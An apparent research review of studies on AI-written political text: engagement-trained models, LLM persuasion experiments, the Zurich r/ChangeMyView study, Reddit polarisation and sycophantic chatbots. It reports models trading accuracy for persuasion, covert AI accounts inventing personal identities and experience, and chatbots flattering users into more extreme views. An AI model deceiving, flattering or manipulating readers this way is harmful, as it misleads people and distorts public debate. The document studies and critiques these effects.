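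Training a model to attract comments instead of votes could give a very different result. In the Tokyo study, ragebait drew extra replies and quotes but hardly any extra likes. A model trained to attract replies would therefore be rewarded more for provoking people than one trained to attract likes. In an early experiment, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019, *Clickbait?*) trained a headline writer using a reward from a scorer that had learned from headlines with many comments. People judged 60.8% of its headlines to be sensational. Sensational headlines need not be angry, but the result shows that a reward based on comments can teach a model to write them.

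The choice of measure also matters to publishers. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) found that more polarising content kept a news site's readers on the site for longer but made them less likely to subscribe and more likely to cancel. A publisher that trained a model to increase time on the site might get more polarising text than if it trained the model to win subscribers.

The largest experiment on real reactions to a trained model's text tested adverts, not political messages. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 2 Chat 7B on records of which adverts people had clicked. Over ten weeks, Meta gave about 35,000 advertisers either this model or one trained to imitate good adverts. The share of views that led to a click was 6.7% higher, in relative terms, with the click-trained model than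 with the other. This shows that training on past behaviour can change how a real audience responds. The experiment's main measures were clicks and the number of adverts written, not the adverts' tone.

### Which goals make a model more provocative

The effect depends on what the training rewards and who supplies the reactions:

| Training goal | Source of the reactions | Effect on tone |
|---|---|---|
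| Win elections (El and Zou) | Simulated voters | Populist language in 1.4 to 3.3 more speeches per hundred with the first audience |
| Make news engaging (Cheng and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini's rewrites | Polarisation up 1.75 points on a ten-point scale |
| Make news engaging and limit polarisation (Cheng and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini's rewrites | Polarisation up 0.80 points |
| Win upvotes, with chat prompts (Scott and Roberts) | Reddit users' past votes | Toxicity down in five of six models |
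| Win upvotes, with Reddit prompts (Scott and Roberts) | Reddit users' past votes | Toxicity up in three models, down in three |
| Win clicks on adverts (Jiang and colleagues) | Facebook users' past clicks | Tone not among the main measures |

Training a model for approval can make its political text more inflammatory even when nobody asks for that, but researchers have shown this only with simulated voters, and the increase was a few speeches in every hundred. Evidence from real votes is mixed and comes from general conversation, not political argument. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on real people's reactions to political text and then measured how provocative it became. The most revealing experiment would reward the model for getting replies, because provocative posts attract so many of them.

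## How far language models persuade, and whether provocation helps

Votes, clicks and replies show what an audience picks or reacts to, but not whether anyone's opinion changed. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of political persuasion by language models, measured opinions directly. It ran three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political statements, and compared how much supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and different prompts changed people's opinions.

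Each participant rated their agreement with a statement about UK politics from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants were paid the same if they stopped after two turns. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group who had no such conversation, adjusting for everyone's first ratings. Without extra training for persuasion, the smallest model raised agreement by about 1 point, and the most persuasive, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised it by about 12.

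### Copying persuasive conversations or choosing persuasive replies

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways to make a model more persuasive. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment.

For the second method, they fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At every turn, Llama wrote at least 12 candidate replies, this reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

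Choosing among the model's replies added 2.32 points to a persuasive effect of about 7.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). That p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.7 points, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The 2.32 points came from using a filter to select Llama's replies. The team did not change the model's weights, so without the filter its output would be as it was before.

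Imitation may have failed because a conversation's success depends partly on the participant. Some participants would have changed their minds whatever the model wrote, so the 9,000 examples probably included many ordinary arguments that happened to reach open-minded readers. The reward model learned from about six times as many conversations, including unsuccessful ones, so it had more chance to learn what separated successes from failures.

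A rough formula shows what selection depends on:

gain per reply ≈ c × ρ × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true persuasive effects, and ρ is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's predictions. The constant c is how many standard deviations the best score typically is above the average score. If the scores follow a bell curve, c is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, so each extra candidate helps less than the one before. If a model's replies are all alike, σ is zero and selection doesn't help, however good the predictions are.

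This fits the results for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, where the reward model added only 0.63 points on average to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

The abstract reports that training methods "boosted persuasiveness by as much as 51%". The figure most likely describes the best single case, Llama 3.1 8B, whose effect rose from 5.92 points without the reward model to about 9 with it. The average gain was smaller, about 32% for the two open-weight models and 6% for the commercial ones.

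The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, attributes the 51% increase in persuasiveness to training methods that include supervised fine-tuning. In the experiment, training a small model on persuasive text did not produce an increase of that size, though the press release could easily give readers that impression.

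With the filter, a model small enough to run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use the same technique to get around the safeguards on commercial models. But their filter was itself a GPT-4o model, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Anyone copying the method would need an open-weight substitute or OpenAI's cooperation, as well as thousands of conversations with measured changes in opinion.

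Other training can matter more than either method. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The two are thought to be the same size, so OpenAI's later training probably made the difference, but outsiders cannot see what it involved. By comparison, the researchers estimate that ten times as much computation in pretraining would add 1.59 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.43 points.

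### What the persuasive replies contained

Changing the prompt also made a large difference. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. A plain request to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.34 points, and a prompt that asked for facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, 27% more. The next best prompt had an effect only 1.37 points larger than the plain request's.

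Some techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain request. These included moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first asks about the other person's views and listens at length.

Prompts that produced more factual claims were generally more persuasive. The researchers used GPT-4o to count the statements that a fact-checker could verify, and each additional claim per conversation was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.30 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when the prompt asked for facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. But the researchers randomly assigned only the prompts, not the number of claims, so part of the gain could come from other effects that a prompt asking for evidence may have, such as making replies longer or more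 confident.

The methods that increased persuasion usually reduced accuracy. An AI fact-checker rated claims from 0 to 100, and a claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the share changed with the method:

| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
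|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Reward model choosing replies, open-weight models | +2.32 points | −2.2 points |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | +2.29 points on average | −10 to −16 points in the most persuasive models |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.5 points |

False claims may be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use invented information, it was no more persuasive than when they asked for real facts. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that a model asked for many facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and starts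 to use weaker material.

### One message or a conversation

People who write political comments online usually post one message and may never speak to most of its readers. The main results come from conversations, which give the model more chances to answer objections, so they probably overstate how persuasive a single comment would be.

Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation with the model. GPT-4o's message had a persuasive effect of 6.1 points, compared with 9.0 for a conversation. For GPT-4.5, the effects were 6.9 and 10.5 points. Reading one message therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

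Conversation had a clear advantage over single messages at first, but most of it had faded a month later. GPT-4o's conversations then had an effect of 3.17 points and its single messages 3.00, with margins of error of about 1.0 and 1.5 respectively.

Even the single-message figures are probably too high for ordinary comments. The participants were taking a paid survey and had a reason to read all 200 words. Someone scrolling through a thread can stop reading a comment after the first line, and there are rival comments above and below it.

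### The 2026 contest with expert persuaders

A small change in opinion is easier to interpret when compared with what a skilled person can achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments in which models and people tried to persuade participants in written conversations. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to argue from facts.

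The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other opponents were members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm.

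| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers calculated these leads using AI's average across three of the experiments. When they compared debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the lead was 6.0 points.

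Coaching helped the debaters only slightly, if at all. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions, in which they practised against the AI, reviewed their old conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +2.5. The AI's lead over them was 4.1 points.

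The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the team limited it to human length and speed. Without these limits, its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, compared with 54 words and about 95 seconds for the debaters. With replies of about 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds, its lead was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The number of factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12.

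The restricted version better reflects comment sections, where a 300-word reply would stand out. With its length restricted, the AI was no more persuasive than coached champion debaters, but it still had about twice the effect of random members of the public. Unlike a debater, it can also write to thousands of people at once.

The researchers think AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it delivers. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants were poor judges of whether the claims were true. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of inaccurate claims (0.05).

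The team surveyed participants again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. A single contact with a persuasive model therefore has little effect months later, and repeated contact could matter more than the strength of any one message.

### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

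Researchers at the University of Zurich tested single model-written comments on people who did not know they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted the comments on r/ChangeMyView, the subreddit whose posts Churina and Jaidka used for training, from accounts that appeared to belong to people. Users there award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The researchers reported the results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

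The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three arms. In the generic arm, the models received only the post. In the personalised arm, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's past posts. In the "community aligned" arm, the comments came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on earlier comments that had won deltas. For each comment, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a model chose the best one in a knockout tournament.

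| Source of comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned (fine-tuned) | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The fine-tuned model won deltas about half as often as the generic arm. If the 478 posts in the analysis were split evenly, it won about 14 deltas and the generic arm about 27. The gap of 7.8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7.3, so it is only slightly larger than chance could easily explain.

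The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned arm used only GPT-4o, while the other two used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Claude or Llama may have been better at this task. Still, the result agrees with the survey experiments, in which training on successful conversations added almost nothing. It also fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning moves a model towards the typical member of a forum, since an ordinary user's comment rarely wins a delta.

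The comparison with people favours the models in some respects. Each model-written comment was chosen over 15 other drafts, while the human figure covers whatever users chose to post. The team also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered because someone later deleted them. If people whose minds had not changed were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates would be too high. But the gap is large, and even the fine-tuned arm did better than about 88% of individual regular commenters.

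*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that people objected to the hidden accounts, invented identities and profiling without consent, and that Reddit banned the accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed describe the experiment in their abstract as "halted following ethical backlash", but in their chronology it ended before the researchers told the moderators about it in March 2025 and before the public objections.

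Reddit let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed all 1,532 of them. A model labelled each comment for the tactics it used:

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the other person | 93.3% |
| Citing outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
| Conceding a point or agreeing in part | 72.6% |
| Appealing to personal experience | 64.7% |
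| Claiming an identity, such as a profession or nationality | 42.9% |
| Letting emotion take the place of reasoning | 19.8% |

Jaidka and Ahmed describe the models' comments as more adversarial than human ones. This is partly because the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the post in some way. Their figures for human comments also come from earlier studies, which may have included other kinds of comment. Most of the models' comments combined disagreement with some concession, which is closer to courteous argument than to ragebait.

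The claims of identity are a more serious finding. When a model wrote as a trauma counsellor or an immigrant, it made up personal experience as evidence, which readers had no way to check. In the contest with experts, models persuaded by supplying many claims. Here, they could also add the authority of supposed first-hand experience.

The analysis identifies the tactics the models used but does not link them to deltas, so it cannot show which ones worked. The released comments are not labelled by experimental arm, so nobody can use them to check whether the fine-tuned model wrote more angrily than the others, or whether that was why it won fewer deltas.

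### Persuading opponents

The evidence on whether provocation helps is indirect, because none of these experiments asked a model to be rude or angry. Hackenburg and colleagues' eight prompts covered facts, stories, values, social norms and debate, but not insult or outrage. The evidence also differs for opponents and supporters.

Models can change opponents' minds without provocation. In the contest with expert persuaders, 48% of people who had opposed the statement supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person. The AI's lead was larger among people who agreed less with the statement at the start, though their agreement also had more room to rise. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

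A model can be less persuasive when it seems to belong to the other political side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 people in the United States. Each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works as its supporters claim or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change that belief over three rounds of conversation.

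Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning also showed a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. In the group without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86, so

reduction in persuasion = (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%.

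The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans and did not clearly depend on how much participants distrusted the other party.

People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that some participants might stop paying attention or dismiss the model, but found little sign of either. Participants seem to have treated the conversation as a contest between parties and defended their side. Since the warning made people both more argumentative and less open to persuasion, a model trained to attract replies could become worse at changing minds.

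DiGiuseppe and Robison changed what people believed about ChatGPT but not its instructions, so their experiment does not show directly that provocative wording has the same effect. An insulting comment might do more damage than a warning, because it reveals which side the writer is on and also attacks the reader. It might do less damage if readers attribute it to one person's bad temper. A direct test would be to give opponents calm and hostile versions of the same argument, then measure their opinions.

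Gentle prompts that paid attention to people's feelings did not do especially well either. Deep canvassing and moral reframing were both less persuasive than a plain request, so courtesy alone does not explain the models' success with opponents. The safest reading is that evidence persuades opponents and that visible partisanship makes the text less persuasive to them.

### Rousing supporters

A campaign may want its existing supporters to share a post, give money or vote, without changing anyone's opinion. Experiments on persuasion are badly suited to detecting whether a message does this. A supporter who starts at 95 on a 100-point agreement scale can rise by at most 5 points, even if the message prompts them to start volunteering.

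The finding that facts and evidence work best may apply to changing opinions but not to mobilising people. In reporting the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations packed with information did less to produce political action. That research also found that a model's effect on people's attitudes does not necessarily match its effect on their behaviour.

The contest included one test of action, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI was prompted to explain what a donation would achieve, and participants rated it higher than the canvassers on giving them a concrete plan and on showing what their money would do.

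They also rated it higher on arousing emotion, but they did the same on everything else the researchers asked about, which may only mean that they felt convinced. Giving a few pence to a children's charity is very different from political action, and no opposing party was involved. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The result shows that a model can prompt action without provoking anyone, but not whether anger would have worked better in a political campaign.

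Two findings suggest that provocation might help. Hartmann and colleagues noted that people share posts hostile to the other side especially often, and El and Zou's simulated voters slightly preferred speeches from models that used more populist language. But neither finding shows that an angry message makes real supporters do more than share it.

Sharing could still matter for persuasion, because a weaker message with more readers can change more minds in total. Suppose a hostile tone reduced a comment's persuasive effect by 28%, as the strongest warning about bias did. The comment would then need 1 / (1 − 0.28) ≈ 1.39 times as many readers to have the same total effect. On Japanese X, ragebait gained reposts only slightly faster than other posts, so 39% more readers is possible but not assured. The calculation also assumes that the extra readers are as open to the argument as the first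 ones, which would be wrong if anger spreads the comment mainly among people who already agree.

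## Whether AI-written text divides readers

A comment can make readers think worse of the other party, or change how people on a forum write to one another, even if it changes nobody's opinion on an issue. The evidence about forums comes mainly from posts made before and after AI tools became available. Experiments have measured readers' feelings, but few of them used AI-written attacks.

### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

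In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues examine what happened on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected about 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people. They measured hostility by closeness to the word "hate" and partisan slant by phrases from Congress.

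Comparing the months before and after the release would not be enough, because political talk changes with the seasons anyway. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison period:

effect = (change from autumn to winter, 2022–23) − (change from autumn to winter, 2021–22).

Here autumn means September to November and winter means December to February. If people usually argue less around Christmas, for example, the subtraction removes that effect. The method works only if the change from autumn to winter would have been the same in both years without ChatGPT.

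Wang and colleagues classed authors as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by the average slant of their comments between June and the start of December 2021. On a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), the estimated effect of ChatGPT was −0.0030 for liberal-leaning authors and +0.0026 for conservative-leaning ones, so each group moved towards its own side. Hostility fell by about 0.004 in both groups and toxicity by about 0.002.

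The researchers describe the change in slant as enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. The effect is only 0.003, less than a tenth of the standard deviation, but at least half of all comments score exactly zero, so even a tiny shift moves a comment past many others.

### A drift in the comparison year

Adding up the published regression coefficients gives each group's average slant in all four periods, relative to autumn 2021. Positive numbers are more conservative:

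| Authors | Autumn 2021 | Winter 2021–22 | Autumn 2022 | Winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | 0 | +0.0029 | +0.0043 | +0.0042 |
| Conservative-leaning | 0 | −0.0029 | −0.0020 | −0.0023 |

After ChatGPT's release, liberal-leaning authors hardly moved and conservative-leaning authors moved very slightly towards the centre. Nearly all the estimated polarisation comes from the comparison year, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a change from the previous year's pattern rather than the two groups moving apart in absolute terms.

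The drift in 2021–22 is probably statistical, because the months used to sort the authors include the comparison autumn. If one of someone's ten comments in those months happened to mention "gas prices", which counts as a conservative phrase, the researchers would class that person as conservative-leaning. If the person's next ten comments contain no such phrase, their average returns to zero and they seem to have moved to the centre, even though their views never changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In 2022–23, both autumn and winter fall outside the sorting months, so no similar drift occurs. Subtracting the 2021–22 drift therefore creates apparent polarisation a year later.

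Regression to the mean would also explain where the effect was largest. The estimated effect was nearly four times as large for less active authors as for the most active tenth, and it was concentrated in the most extreme third of each side. Averages based on few comments are less reliable, so the scores of less active authors should move further toward the mean, and so should scores that started at the extremes. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the larger effect among less active authors to their heavier use of ChatGPT.

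The researchers also considered other events, including the midterm elections of 8 November 2022 and a congressional committee's referral of Donald Trump for prosecution on 19 December. They repeated the analysis with earlier cut-off dates and found no similar polarisation. These tests make it less likely that the elections caused the result, but they do not address the sorting problem. The sorting period ended on 1 December 2021, almost exactly a year before ChatGPT's release, so regression to the mean would produce a sudden shift at the date the researchers were testing. Sorting authors by their comments from before September 2021 would avoid this.

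### Calmer comments and echoed posts

The fall in hostility is better supported, because the researchers did not sort authors by hostility and the fall appears within 2022–23. But it is only about 3% of a standard deviation. The fall in toxicity is about 1% of the average score and is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. The researchers found little change in expressions of anger, fear, sadness or surprise.

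ChatGPT may not have caused even this small improvement. A national election campaign ended in the autumn of 2022, unlike in 2021, so comments might have become calmer that winter anyway. Wang and colleagues describe tests with other dates only for slant, not for hostility.

The researchers suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's habits and other people adapted. As evidence, they report that hostility also fell in comments they classed as human-written, both between political allies and between opponents. It fell most among the most active commenters, who showed little sign of using ChatGPT. The end of an election campaign could explain these findings equally well.

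Wang and colleagues could not observe who used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from longer comments, passive verbs, predictable wording and the score of a detector that OpenAI published in 2019. They counted the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted. The detector rated half of all comments as at most 16.5% likely to be written by a human, although three of the study's four periods came before ChatGPT. People must therefore have written many of the comments in the AI-assisted group themselves.

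Wang and colleagues propose that AI-assisted comments echo the post they answer. As evidence, they report that replies in the AI-assisted group moved further from their author's usual slant and towards that of the post. Chatbots tend to agree with what a user gives them, which is known as sycophancy. A liberal who asks ChatGPT to help answer a liberal post might get a stronger version of the same view, while a liberal answering a conservative post might get something more conciliatory. Because the effect between allies was larger, the researchers conclude that echoing divides the forum overall.

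But the measure of slant only counts phrases, so a reply that repeats "gas prices" in mockery scores the same as one that agrees. Comments in the AI-assisted group were also longer, so they had more room for such phrases. It would be better to have people judge whether each reply agreed with the post.

### AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn

Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, used a newer detector to estimate how heavily AI had written or edited 995,629 LinkedIn posts between June 2025 and February 2026. Among posts by the same author, each increase of 0.1 in a post's AI score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments.

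AI-assisted posts were longer and contained fewer links, which accounted for most of the difference in engagement. Provocation does not seem to be the reason, since more positive posts attracted more engagement and the heaviest AI users wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the lightest users.

AI-assisted posts also asked for comments more often, and posts that asked had about 60% more comments. A model trained to attract replies might therefore learn to ask for them before it learned to make people angry.

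Wu and colleagues did not assign anyone to use AI, so other differences between posts could explain the results. For instance, an author may use AI mainly for posts they care about. They also did not measure hostility, and results from a professional network may not hold on a political forum.

### Hostile posts and feelings towards the other party

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) randomly varied what people saw on X to test whether hostile text changes how readers feel. Forum records cannot show this, because people who already dislike the other party may seek out hostile text. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2024 under a different title.

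The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Each installed a browser extension that could reorder their feed as it loaded. A language model checked every political post for eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of them.

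After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the researchers ran two parallel experiments for a week. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds, which reduced the number they saw by 91%. In the other, it added about 11 hostile posts a day from the participant's own political side, an increase of 23%. Control groups in both experiments kept their ordinary feeds.

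Everyone rated their warmth towards people in the other party from 0 to 100, before the experiment and again afterwards:

| Treatment | Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | Anger while using the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 points (0.15 to 4.06) | −5.05 points |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 points (−4.79 to −0.17) | +5.13 points |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Each result is barely statistically significant, but the two experiments support each other because the effects are similar in size and opposite in direction. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term growth in dislike between the US parties. Three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so few could have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

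The effect on anger did not last as long as the effect on warmth towards the other party. When participants looked back on the week afterwards, the treated and control groups did not differ significantly in the anger they reported, but the differences in warmth remained.

The experiment did not compare human and AI authors. If readers cannot tell an AI-written attack from a human one, both should affect them in much the same way. This is an inference, and it applies to posts that attack the other party or democratic rules, not to rude posts in general. A model that merely insults the person it is answering might have no such effect.

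A single hostile post probably has very little effect. The treated group saw about 76 extra hostile posts in a week, and their warmth fell by 2.48 points. If every post contributed equally, each one lowered warmth by about 0.03 points, which is too little for any experiment to detect. The danger from AI would then come from large numbers of posts.

### AI-written attacks and AI accounts

The obvious next experiment is to show people AI-written attacks on the opposing party and then measure how warmly they feel towards that party. Very few studies come close to this. In Donkers and Ziegler (2025), *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, 122 people spent ten minutes on an imitation of X with 30 AI accounts, all discussing universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone.

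Some participants saw a polarised discussion, in which the accounts took extreme positions, used emotional language and rarely acknowledged the other side. Others saw a moderate one, in which the accounts admitted uncertainty and engaged with opposing views. The researchers also varied the balance of posts for and against the policy. All the posts were written beforehand and the accounts did not answer participants, so nobody received a hostile reply.

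A companion paper, *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025), reports that participants found the polarised discussion much more emotional (an effect size of 1.53 standard deviations), more focused on groups (0.73) and less uncertain (−1.26). These figures measure how people saw the discussion rather than how they felt about a political party. Donkers and Ziegler deliberately chose a subject on which few people hold fixed partisan views, so the experiment is a weak guide to arguments between Democrats and Republicans.

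Researchers have run many more experiments on networks in which language models play all the users. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026), each simulated user had an opinion between −1 and +1, and a model updated the readers' opinions after each post. Recommending posts or new contacts raised polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, by up to 0.12. In a related simulation, *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026), a few manipulative users increased polarisation, and countermeasures only partly reversed the increase.

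These findings are about how models respond to text. In the study by Nudo and colleagues, models exaggerated the partisanship of the people they imitated, so simulated readers may be easier to polarise than real ones. Experiments like these can suggest what to test on people but cannot replace those tests.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

People also read political text in private conversations with chatbots, where sycophancy may be a bigger problem than hostility. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their view on a topic such as gun control and how certain they were, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one prompted to validate their beliefs,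 or one prompted to challenge them.

In research covered by PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. The researchers warn that people prefer such chatbots and do not notice the sycophancy, which could create "echo chambers". If supporters and opponents of gun control both became more extreme, that would be ideological polarisation, but not necessarily affective polarisation.

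*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines why a chatbot's agreement can make users more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. A supporter of gun control who asks a sycophantic chatbot about it will get arguments in favour, and may treat each one as new evidence. But the same chatbot would have given an opponent arguments against gun control, so its agreement is almost no evidence of who is right.

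Sycophancy may also make people less willing to settle a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. After one conversation with a sycophantic model about a real conflict in their lives, participants were less willing to take responsibility or make amends. Those conflicts were personal, and people may treat friends differently from political opponents.

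However, in an experiment with 1,500 people, AI advice on 30 economic and social decisions moved people away from their initial leanings on average, according to an abstract reproduced by the website Human Progress. This happened even though the model flattered them and favoured considerations on their side. Most of the experts surveyed had predicted the opposite. One-sided advice may still mention something a person had overlooked. A chatbot prompted to validate the user's beliefs is less likely to do this, so Rathje and colleagues' result may overstate the effect of ordinary chatbots on political views.

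### Conversations designed to reduce dislike

Chatbots can also make people feel warmer towards the other party. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, tested this in five studies with 3,960 US partisans. In one study, 500 Democrats and Republicans talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party and answered questions about the environment. Their warmth towards that party rose by 4.3 points out of 100.

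That study had no control group, but another did. In it, Democrats who talked to a "Republican" chatbot afterwards rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, compared with about 17 for those who had argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs or played a video game, so talking to a chatbot was not enough by itself to make people warmer toward Republicans.

The conversations seem to have worked partly by correcting mistaken beliefs. Democrats had assumed that the typical Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. The chatbot also understated Republicans' support, but by less than the Democrats had. Models often caricature partisans, so a chatbot could instead exaggerate more than its readers do and make their mistakes worse.

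Lira Luttges and colleagues conclude that information mattered more than friendliness. In the study of 500 people, those who found the chatbot informative warmed more, while the link between warming and perceived empathy just missed statistical significance. But the difference between the two links was well within the range of chance, so friendliness may matter about as much as information.

A chatbot may also reach people who would avoid a human opponent. Participants would accept about ten minutes of thinking about their own death to avoid a three-minute talk about immigration with a human, but only about five minutes to avoid one with an AI. In a further study, participants chose between a real conversation with an opponent and three minutes of thinking about death. Among those who had first talked to a chatbot that represented the opposing party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with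 61% of those who had talked about cats and dogs.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, by Kim, Seckin and colleagues, examines the effects of a chatbot's claimed party and its opinion separately. The researchers had 1,983 people discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. The baseline was a chatbot that claimed to share the participant's party and agreed with them.

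When a supposed opponent agreed with them, participants became less affectively polarised, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other party. When a supposed ally disagreed, the gap in warmth between the parties shrank by about 3 points, mostly because participants felt colder towards their own side. Participants' positions did not become more or less extreme in any group.

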